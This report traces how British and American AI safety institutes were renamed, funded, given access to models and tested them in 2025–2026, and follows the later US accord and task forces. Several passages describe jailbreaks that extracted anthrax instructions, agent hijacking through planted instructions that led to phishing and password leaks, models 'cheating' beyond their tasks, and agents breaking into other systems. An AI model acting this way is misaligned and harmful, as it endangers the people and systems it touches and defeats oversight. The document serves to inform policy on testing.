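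It was possible to argue for more attention to present concerns without dismissing remote ones. Christy Hoffman, the head of UNI Global Union, warned in remarks prepared for the summit that even modest projections had AI displacing many millions of workers within five years. In a speech published by the United Nations, the UN secretary-general told leaders that AI's power was "in the hands of a few" and that most developing countries were being left out. The press kit cited forecasts that the sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023. Hoffman's figures were also projections, but the industry was plainly concentrated.

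The statement gave these concerns more prominence than they had at Bletchley, making priorities of work, access, market concentration and the environment. Müller and Spielkamp, writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, thought the debate on AI's sustainability had become a permanent part of international politics. But David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the text still did not adequately address real-world harms or the inequities that keep smaller countries from taking part. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique complained that words like "inclusive" mean nothing unless the signatories agree on a definition, and that on fundamental rights they had only promised to keep talking. RUSI also found discussion of current harms muted.

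A common complaint about Bletchley was that talk of catastrophe had crowded out the harms AI was already doing. In Paris there was far less talk of catastrophe, but much of the space went to investment rather than to those harms. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering calling for an end to the summits and for governments to concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies instead. India was already expected to host the next summit.

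## Britain's institute changes its name to AI Security Institute, 2025 to 2026

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. The initials, AISI, stayed the same. Within ten days the government had explained the decision in a press release, Kyle's speech, a letter to a Commons committee and a written statement to Parliament. The four texts are consistent on most of the changes but differ on loss of control over AI.

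### What the documents changed and what they kept

The UK government press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the practical changes. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the defence ministry, and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

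Bias was the only subject clearly cut from the institute's work. The science ministry (DSIT) had included it in its 2023 plan for the institute. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the institute's staff were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" and that they were scientists, not politicians. Bias can be measured without policing opinions, though Kyle's remarks suggest otherwise. For example, a tester can submit the same job application under different names and see whether a model ranks them differently, without taking any view on free speech. Vance had complained in Paris that European rules made American companies police opinions. Kyle may have chosen his words partly with Washington in mind, though he did not say so.

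Kyle told the Munich audience that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". That day's press release does not mention loss of control. Kyle (2025) raised it again, in milder terms, in his letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. He cited Bengio's report and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the government must not ignore them. A journalist who read only the press release could easily have concluded that AISI now studied only the risks from criminals and hostile states.

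Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He said the government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. He assured companies that testing was not a barrier to market access, and ended by calling on democracies to maintain their leadership in AI. The speech therefore framed AI as a matter of both national security and competition, though in gentler language than Vance had used.

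Kyle implied that the new name only corrected a label. In a news clip by Brooksl, he said he wanted to be honest with the public "about the work we're actually doing". His written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), described the institute's priorities as those its staff had "always focussed on", and he said in the press release that its work "won't change". Yet the government also called the institute "revitalised" and the announcement a "reset". Both descriptions could be true if ministers meant to continue the existing research but drop bias as a topic, which the institute's joint tests with the Americans had not covered.

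### How AISI has divided its effort since

The institute kept its funding after the name change. DSIT's annual accounts (2026) show £240 million for AISI in the department's research budget for the four years from April 2026. That is about £60 million a year, compared with an earlier CSIS estimate of about £50 million. AISI's American counterpart receives about an eighth as much funding, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. AISI had grown to more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models.

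DSIT reports the £240 million as a single sum, so the institute's publications and grants are a better guide to its priorities. The table compares those publications and grants with the 2023 plan and the February 2025 documents.

| Area | Plan in 2023 | Documents of February 2025 | Work since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Included | A priority | Tests at several skill levels; comparison of open and closed models |
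| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | A priority | Tests of scientific knowledge and of help to non-experts; attempts to break safeguards |
| Loss of control | Included | Prominent in the speech, absent from the press release | Research on autonomy and on models that break the rules of a task |
| Alignment research | Not one of the four areas for evaluation | Not mentioned | Grants through the Alignment Project |
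| Effects on society | Bias and manipulation | Bias excluded | Research on persuasion; a partnership on voice AI |

Many of the AI Security Institute's published figures concern cybersecurity. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of tests, in which hacking tasks were graded by the experience a person would need. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about 50% in 2025. During 2025 the institute also tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which can require up to ten years' experience. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that the length of some cyber tasks that models can complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months.

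One expert-level success is weak evidence of how reliably a model could repeat it. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI showed that standard evaluations cap the computing power an AI agent can use, and that raising the cap changes both the agent's measured ability and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. A low score may therefore reflect only a tight cap on computing power.

In another 2026 study, the institute compared the hacking abilities of open models with those of closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. For each open model, staff looked for closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between the release dates. The institute found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

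The size of the gap between closed and open models matters for policy because nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released. If testers find a dangerous hacking ability in a new closed model, defenders may have only about half a year before people can download an open model with a similar ability. By publishing the comparison, AISI was also more open about foreign models than Kyle had suggested in Munich.

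AISI tests both AI models' knowledge of biology and how well their safeguards hold. *The New York Times* observed a safeguard test for a May 2026 article, which The Indian Express reprinted as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients for anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it supplied a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The team reports such weaknesses to the developer, which tries to fix them and tells the team what it has changed.

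In one sign that this cooperation helps, DSIT reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak" rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. A universal jailbreak is a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The added time should deter casual users, but several hours is very little for a foreign intelligence service, and the institute could still get past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

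According to the same release, models now outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously beyond them. The laboratory result comes closer to measuring uplift than the multiple-choice questions in the 2024 joint tests did.

AISI has also continued to study dangers that don't involve a hostile actor. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that in 2025 the institute found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model behaved harmfully of its own accord. Later research examined "cheating", in which a model goes beyond its task or breaks the testers' rules. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), AISI's findings suggest that cheating could become harder to detect and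 more damaging as models improve, especially in cybersecurity.

The institute's directors were much more worried by November 2026. In de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they said they believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also wrote that AI improving itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". Their warning to the prime minister about loss of control was expert judgement, not a test result, but it came after the institute had put "security" in its name.

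AISI also funds alignment research. In February 2026 it announced the first grant recipients of its Alignment Project and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. Part of that money comes from the partners, so it cannot be compared directly with the institute's own budget of about £60 million a year, but it is substantial support for a subject that none of the February 2025 documents mentioned.

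AISI also still studies AI's effects on society. It ran large-scale experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive and published them in the journal *Science*. It has also partnered with the company ElevenLabs to study the security and societal implications of AI-generated voices. The persuasion experiments fall under the manipulation research planned in 2023, but neither project replaces work on discrimination.

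### Two criticisms, and Hogarth's reply

The Ada Lovelace Institute immediately criticised the change. Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that Michael Birtwistle, its associate director, feared AISI might be "focusing exclusively on a far narrower set of concerns and risks". Birtwistle welcomed quick action on criminal misuse but was deeply concerned that the government had removed bias from AISI's scope. He was unsure who would now deal with the harms that AISI had been expected to study. He also mentioned inequality, jobs and the environment.

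His fear of an exclusive focus on national security has not come true, given the work on alignment, cheating and persuasion, but he was right about bias. Kyle's letter to Onwurah partly answered his question about who would take it on: DSIT would continue to support technical and social solutions to bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, and promote responsible adoption through its AI assurance work. Those programmes may help companies and public bodies that use AI, but as Kyle described them, they do not involve testing frontier models before release, when AISI had the access and staff to look for bias.

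Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, had a different objection. She took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. She thought this dangerous because such models have security flaws and adversaries could extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate these risks but warned against superficial checks that would clear the systems before they were ready. She argued that evaluation must be insulated from industry partnerships.

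*The New York Times* reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, so its published results do not look like an attempt to clear models too easily. The defence work is harder to judge from outside. Kyle wrote that its purpose was to assess "dual-use" scientific abilities, those with both civilian and military uses, which is different from preparing the armed forces to use the models.

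Khlaaf's point about independence is stronger. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. A different unit of DSIT negotiated it, but the same ministry was now responsible for both testing Anthropic's models and promoting their use. AISI itself has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. These ties give the ministry a reason to avoid quarrels with the companies whose models it tests, though they do not prove that anyone softened a finding.

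Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said in the government's press release that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security" and that its scientists had always evaluated serious risks to the public. He called the criminal misuse team and the closer ties with the national security community the next stage of that work.

The joint tests of 2024 support Hogarth's claim, as does DSIT's original plan to draw on defence and intelligence experts. But in that plan DSIT used "AI security" only to mean protecting AI systems from attack, which was never the institute's main work. His claim holds only if "security" means protecting the public from serious harm. That is roughly what DSIT had called "safety", except that safety had also included research on bias.

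British officials and politicians have continued to use "security" in that wider sense. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered a parliamentary question, under the heading of national security, about models that might evade human control. His answer described AISI's work with developers (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The new name has therefore narrowed Britain's agenda less than a strict definition of security would suggest.

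### Access that others can withdraw

AISI still cannot require a company to hand over a model, though for most of its history this mattered less than one might expect. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and restricted access because of the model's hacking abilities, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days later. Narayan told Reuters in August that early access to such models was "really, really unique" and that only Britain and the United States had it, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

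The arrangement broke down in September, when Anthropic did not give AISI the next version, Mythos 5.1. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, acknowledged this in a letter to a Commons committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that AISI still tested some of the world's most capable models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When an opposition leader asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the withheld model in Parliament, Burnham spoke about the risks and benefits of AI for national security. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports that a government spokesperson later cited the Astra test.

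On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Burnham was in New York that week, proposing a leading international role for AISI. According to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

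A senior American official told Politico that the administration made the request because it wanted to examine new models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* nevertheless describes the request as a change for AISI. The British institute had received Mythos very quickly in April, so American agencies had either finished with that model first or applied the policy less strictly.

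The stated reason is awkward for Britain because its government had presented AISI as a security body whose findings would protect the country and its allies. On that view, a powerful hacking model is sensitive, and an ally can reasonably want to examine it first. Institutes that stress shared safety can argue that every country gains from early testing, but this argument is weaker when each government's first duty is to protect its own systems.

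*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. On 12 October Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited recent talks with the American government and the companies, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He did not name all the models, and Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's report, so his announcement does not establish that AISI received Mythos 5.1.

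Narayan cautioned that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

### Proposals to put testing into law

Before the institute changed its name, the Labour Party's election manifesto had promised binding regulation of the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the government for having introduced no bill more than a year later. It proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans, with AISI as the regulator enforcing it.

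Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill for such a ban in September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it. The bill defines superintelligence by its ability to seriously damage the United Kingdom's security by making human authorities ineffective, so it too treats loss of control as a security matter. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes this one as unlikely to get far without the government's support.

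Ministers were more cautious. In August, Narayan said he would consider regulation to force testing before release if it seemed the right mechanism. By October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the government planned to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover loss of control and AI-powered attacks, and to look at how organisations should identify and report serious incidents and near misses.

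Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Incident reporting was only under consideration, and it might apply only to the victims, such as operators of essential services. A hospital might then have to report that an AI agent had broken into its systems, while the company that built the agent would have no such duty.

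On 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a more detailed proposal in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praised AISI's work but found that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to models before release or disclosure of incidents, and did not settle what would happen if AISI and a company disagreed about a model's safety. It identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to stop a release.

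The committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training, prohibit a release or suspend a service.

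Keeping AISI separate from the regulator seems sensible. Companies discuss weaknesses with AISI partly because it cannot punish them, and they might be less frank if the same staff could halt a release. But if companies know that AISI passes its findings to the regulator, they may treat it as an inspector anyway. Parliament would have to decide what AISI must pass on and what it may keep confidential.

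A British law would also have limited reach over American and Chinese developers. The committee acknowledged that most of the leading models come from firms outside British jurisdiction. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, but in 2025 Kyle had ruled out using AISI's tests as a barrier to market access. Even that condition might fail if Washington told a company to withhold a model, because the company could comply with both governments by not selling it in Britain, and AISI would still not have tested it. The condition would be even harder to apply to open models, because people can download them from abroad.

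Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access to unreleased models. It could help British companies that test AI, set requirements for models used in critical infrastructure, and study ways to verify what AI systems and agents are doing. Much of this work would not require early access, though supporting the testing industry would take AISI beyond its current remit. They also warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly. These activities would make AISI useful even during a dispute with Washington, but they could not replace tests that find dangerous abilities before a model reaches the public.

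Burnham asked AISI to publish its directors' warning on 30 November. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he wanted independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risk. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models. Companies were still free to decline.

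## The American institute under two new names, 2025 to 2026

American companies could also decline a test by their own government. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The institute remained part of NIST throughout.

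### Lutnick's six tasks

Lutnick complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", although the old institute had regulated nobody. He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He objected to how the Biden administration had used the term but kept the framing, promising in the next sentence that commercial AI would remain secure to "our national security standards".

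He then gave the centre six tasks.

| Task | Main framing | Old or new |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards | Protection of AI systems from attack | Old |
| Sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | National security | Old; the first agreements date from 2024 |
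| Compare American and adversary systems, and track the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Competition | New |
| Look for back doors, other weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | National security | New |
| Develop and run tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | National security | Old; the TRAINS taskforce already did this |
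| Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and ensure American dominance of international AI standards | Competition | New |

Half of the list therefore continued existing work, and the other half, which was new, dealt only with other countries. The last task, arguing abroad against rules for American technology, fits badly with the others because it gives the body a reason to find few dangers in American models.

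The word "demonstrable" also matters because, read strictly, it excludes loss of control, which Lutnick did not mention. Testers can show that a model writes a working cyber-attack, but they cannot easily show today that a more capable model will escape control in two years. But "such as" leaves the list open, and an experiment in which a model resists shutdown would surely count as a demonstration. The old institute had published nothing on deception or resistance to shutdown either, so Lutnick narrowed the institute's stated remit more than its published work.

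MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, took him to mean that the centre would not abandon safety. Some technical work continued. CAISI kept testing for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. It described this testing as a continuation of work it had published a year earlier. NIST also lists a joint exercise that CAISI and the British institute carried out under their new names.

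### American against "adversary" AI

The president's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Lutnick had already asked for such comparisons in June, but not for their publication.

CAISI released its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September. It compared three of the company's models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

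The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents on American frontier models to obey planted instructions. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

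Two other findings are weaker. CAISI reported that an American model cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance, but this was one of four American models. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as American models did, but this count does not show whether American models repeat misleading claims by their own government. In December, CAISI (2025) ran a larger version of the test and reported a "CCP alignment score", which measures political bias. Britain had just told its own institute not to work on political bias.

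The evaluation's framing is easier to criticize than its numbers. Lutnick presented it as "American vs. adversary AI", announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* highlighted the phrase "adversary AI". The evidence concerned three models from one Chinese company, DeepSeek. It supports caution about that company but not about foreign AI in general, since CAISI had tested no French or Canadian models, for example. Lutnick's department also promotes American exports, which gives buyers abroad a reason to distrust results that may well be accurate.

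### How CAISI measured an eight-month gap

CAISI published its next major test of a DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026, and this test was more careful. It used item response theory, a method from school examinations, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half when ability matches difficulty and approaches 1 as ability increasingly exceeds difficulty. The staff found the values that best fitted all the results and put abilities on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

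V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put it about eight months behind the frontier.

According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with American models only two months old. The disagreement comes largely from the choice of tests. V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one university mathematics competition (96% each) and came close on graduate-level science questions (90% against 96%). It fell far behind on hacking (32% against 71%), rewriting software in another programming language (44% against 78%) and abstract reasoning (46% against 79%).

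CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which answers the suspicion that it picked them to get a particular result. But it gave each of five fields equal weight, so a single test of abstract reasoning counted as much as three in mathematics, and other sensible weights would give a different number of months. The software test is private, which keeps developers from training their models on the answers but also keeps outsiders from checking CAISI's scores. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

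CAISI also found that V4 Pro cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Its headline about cost the previous September had said the opposite. That CAISI published the new result suggests its staff were not simply writing what they were told to write.

### A dismissed director and a halt to publication

By then the centre had lost a director. The administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026, and he left after four days. Accounts of his departure differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a change of plan. A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, says that the White House abruptly asked him to resign and that some officials blamed the White House's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced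 him.

Fall's first weeks looked promising. On 5 May he announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST (2026), and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. That is much better access than testers seem to have had to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the centre had kept testing, although people had expected it to turn from safety to acceleration under Trump.

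Later that month the White House had the announcement removed from the website. In May the consortium of companies, universities and other groups that NIST had assembled around the institute in 2024 dropped "safety" from its name, as the centre had.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which covers the cyber abilities of advanced models. He told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to create a classified process for measuring those abilities, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Lutnick had given CAISI the lead only on unclassified tests, and the order put other agencies in charge of classified ones.

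A week later the Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order. Testing continued internally. According to the Journal's sources, some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House, worried that overzealous testing by anyone would slow down releases.

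There is a real argument for secrecy, since a public report on which model hacks best is useful to hackers. But the Action Plan had ordered CAISI to publish, and a Republican senator, Ted Budd, asked for the reports to resume. In a letter of 26 June, he accepted the NSA's role but argued that open findings help American researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). National security and competition therefore conflicted, because Cairncross wanted to keep the findings from adversaries and Budd wanted customers to see them.

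The halt was incomplete, at least at first. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but includes a share value from 17 July, so CAISI must have finished it more than a month after the order. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, or the halt may have taken effect slowly.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it was released in June. It estimated that the model matched an American model from six months earlier in overall ability, and one from four months earlier in hacking ability. The four-month figure is consistent with the British institute's estimate.

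The findings on safeguards were mixed. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a marked contrast with the DeepSeek models of 2025. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved writing code to exploit a software flaw, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. CAISI tested the American models with their commercial filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. This approach fairly tests what a criminal could get from each model, but it does not compare the services that Z.ai and its American rivals sell. CAISI warned that Z.ai's own service might give different results.

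### Tests without influence

In July Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* judged that the centre had been sidelined, though it was not under threat. The administration had put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and had delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI apparently tested the restricted Anthropic model days before it went offline, and someone briefed Fall on its abilities, but the outcome seems to have depended on which officials and businessmen the president listened to.

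Transformer also reported that the companies' documents on GPT-5.6 and on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because it may have reported its findings in confidence. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, still worked there as head of AI safety.

Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director alongside his main job. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre still had no permanent leader and was publishing no research. The administration had changed the centre's name twice but kept its allocation at the $10 million a year set by Biden's officials, about one eighth of its British counterpart's.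 Transformer put the ratio at almost six to one, perhaps because it used an older British figure.

The third name uses President Trump's term for AI. In September 2026 Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, by which he means AI in general, not systems that surpass humans. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's general page on AI, has had that title since at least 30 September. The name CAISSI replaces "AI" with the new term and keeps "standards" and "innovation" from the 2025 name, so readers can infer little about the institute's work from the change.

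In a less visible change that may matter more, the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices, two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) on condition of anonymity. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that politics will now influence the centre's judgements on everything from hacking to biological weapons, and that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The summer's export controls lend some support to this hopeful view, because the testers had evidence then but little say. The critics' fear is also well founded, though the White House had already removed a director and stopped publication without any such arrangement. The centre therefore had little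 independence left to lose over its leadership or publications, but its staff could still lose control over the content of their findings. As long as the reports stay secret, nobody outside government could tell if that happened.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary pact that Trump called morally binding. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI business, which is now part of SpaceX. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report from iDNES.cz, each company committed to set up internal controls to monitor what its AI can do, create teams to run those controls, work with independent outside auditors, and form an independent committee to oversee the teams.

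Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, yet the White House accord he endorsed includes commitments about models that misbehave with no enemy involved. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that auditors will assess whether systems work as their designers intended, and that companies will try to stop their tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems.

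None of the four commitments gives CAISSI a role. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what government testing is for if companies check themselves or hire others to do it. One answer is that an auditor whom the company pays and can dismiss needs a standard that the company did not write. CAISSI could write one without new legal power, since Lutnick's first task for it was to help develop voluntary standards.

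### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Its stated purpose, to ensure that America continues to lead the world, frames AI as a competition. A White House website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says the country is in a race and intends to win it. The Force is also to handle relations with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

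Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the government's own testing centre.

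Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thinks appointing Clayton and Michael makes model safety a national security matter that officials settle in secret, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He is right about the two men's jobs, but he doesn't mention Ferguson, whose commission is the main federal consumer protection agency. The Brennan Center had doubted the administration's capacity for oversight since June. In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), it blamed cuts to agencies, contradictory views on regulation and the influence of outside interests.

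Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter in mid-October. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". If the 120-day clock started when the Force adopted its charter, it ends in mid-February 2027.

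The Justice Department has since created its own task force as its main contact with Clayton's. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the new task force's job as coordinating prosecutions, protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, and promoting innovation "without burdensome regulation".

Coordinators and prosecutors still need someone who can examine a model. If a company reports that its agent broke out of a test, someone must work out how and whether other models could do the same. CAISSI has suitable staff for this, but with $10 million and an acting director it could not investigate many incidents at once.

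On 3 December members of the Force met the accord's signatories and set deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will monitor the alignment of its models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due, the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, which they are to write themselves. They also "will aim" to have held a first meeting of each independent committee by then.

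## The network drops the word safety, and the New Delhi summit, 2025 to 2026

By the summer of 2025 the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names, but they still belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In early December CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, where they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The ten members stayed the same. Britain became coordinator, which meant leading the work on shared guidance in 2026.

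In the UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), officials explained the new name briefly, citing the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. They argued that good testing builds public trust, and that trust leads people to adopt AI, which brings jobs and growth. The word "safety" appears in the release only as part of the old name.

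### Retreat or common ground

*International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, describes the change as a move towards rigorous methods and away from "institutional safety frameworks". Some evidence suggests that this was a retreat from safety. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which members agreed. All eight concern method, such as stating a test's purpose in advance and reporting how uncertain the results are, and none specifies a danger that testers should look for. Surprisingly for former safety institutes, the members did not agree on whether evaluations should use a "risk model", an account of how the ability under test could lead to harm.

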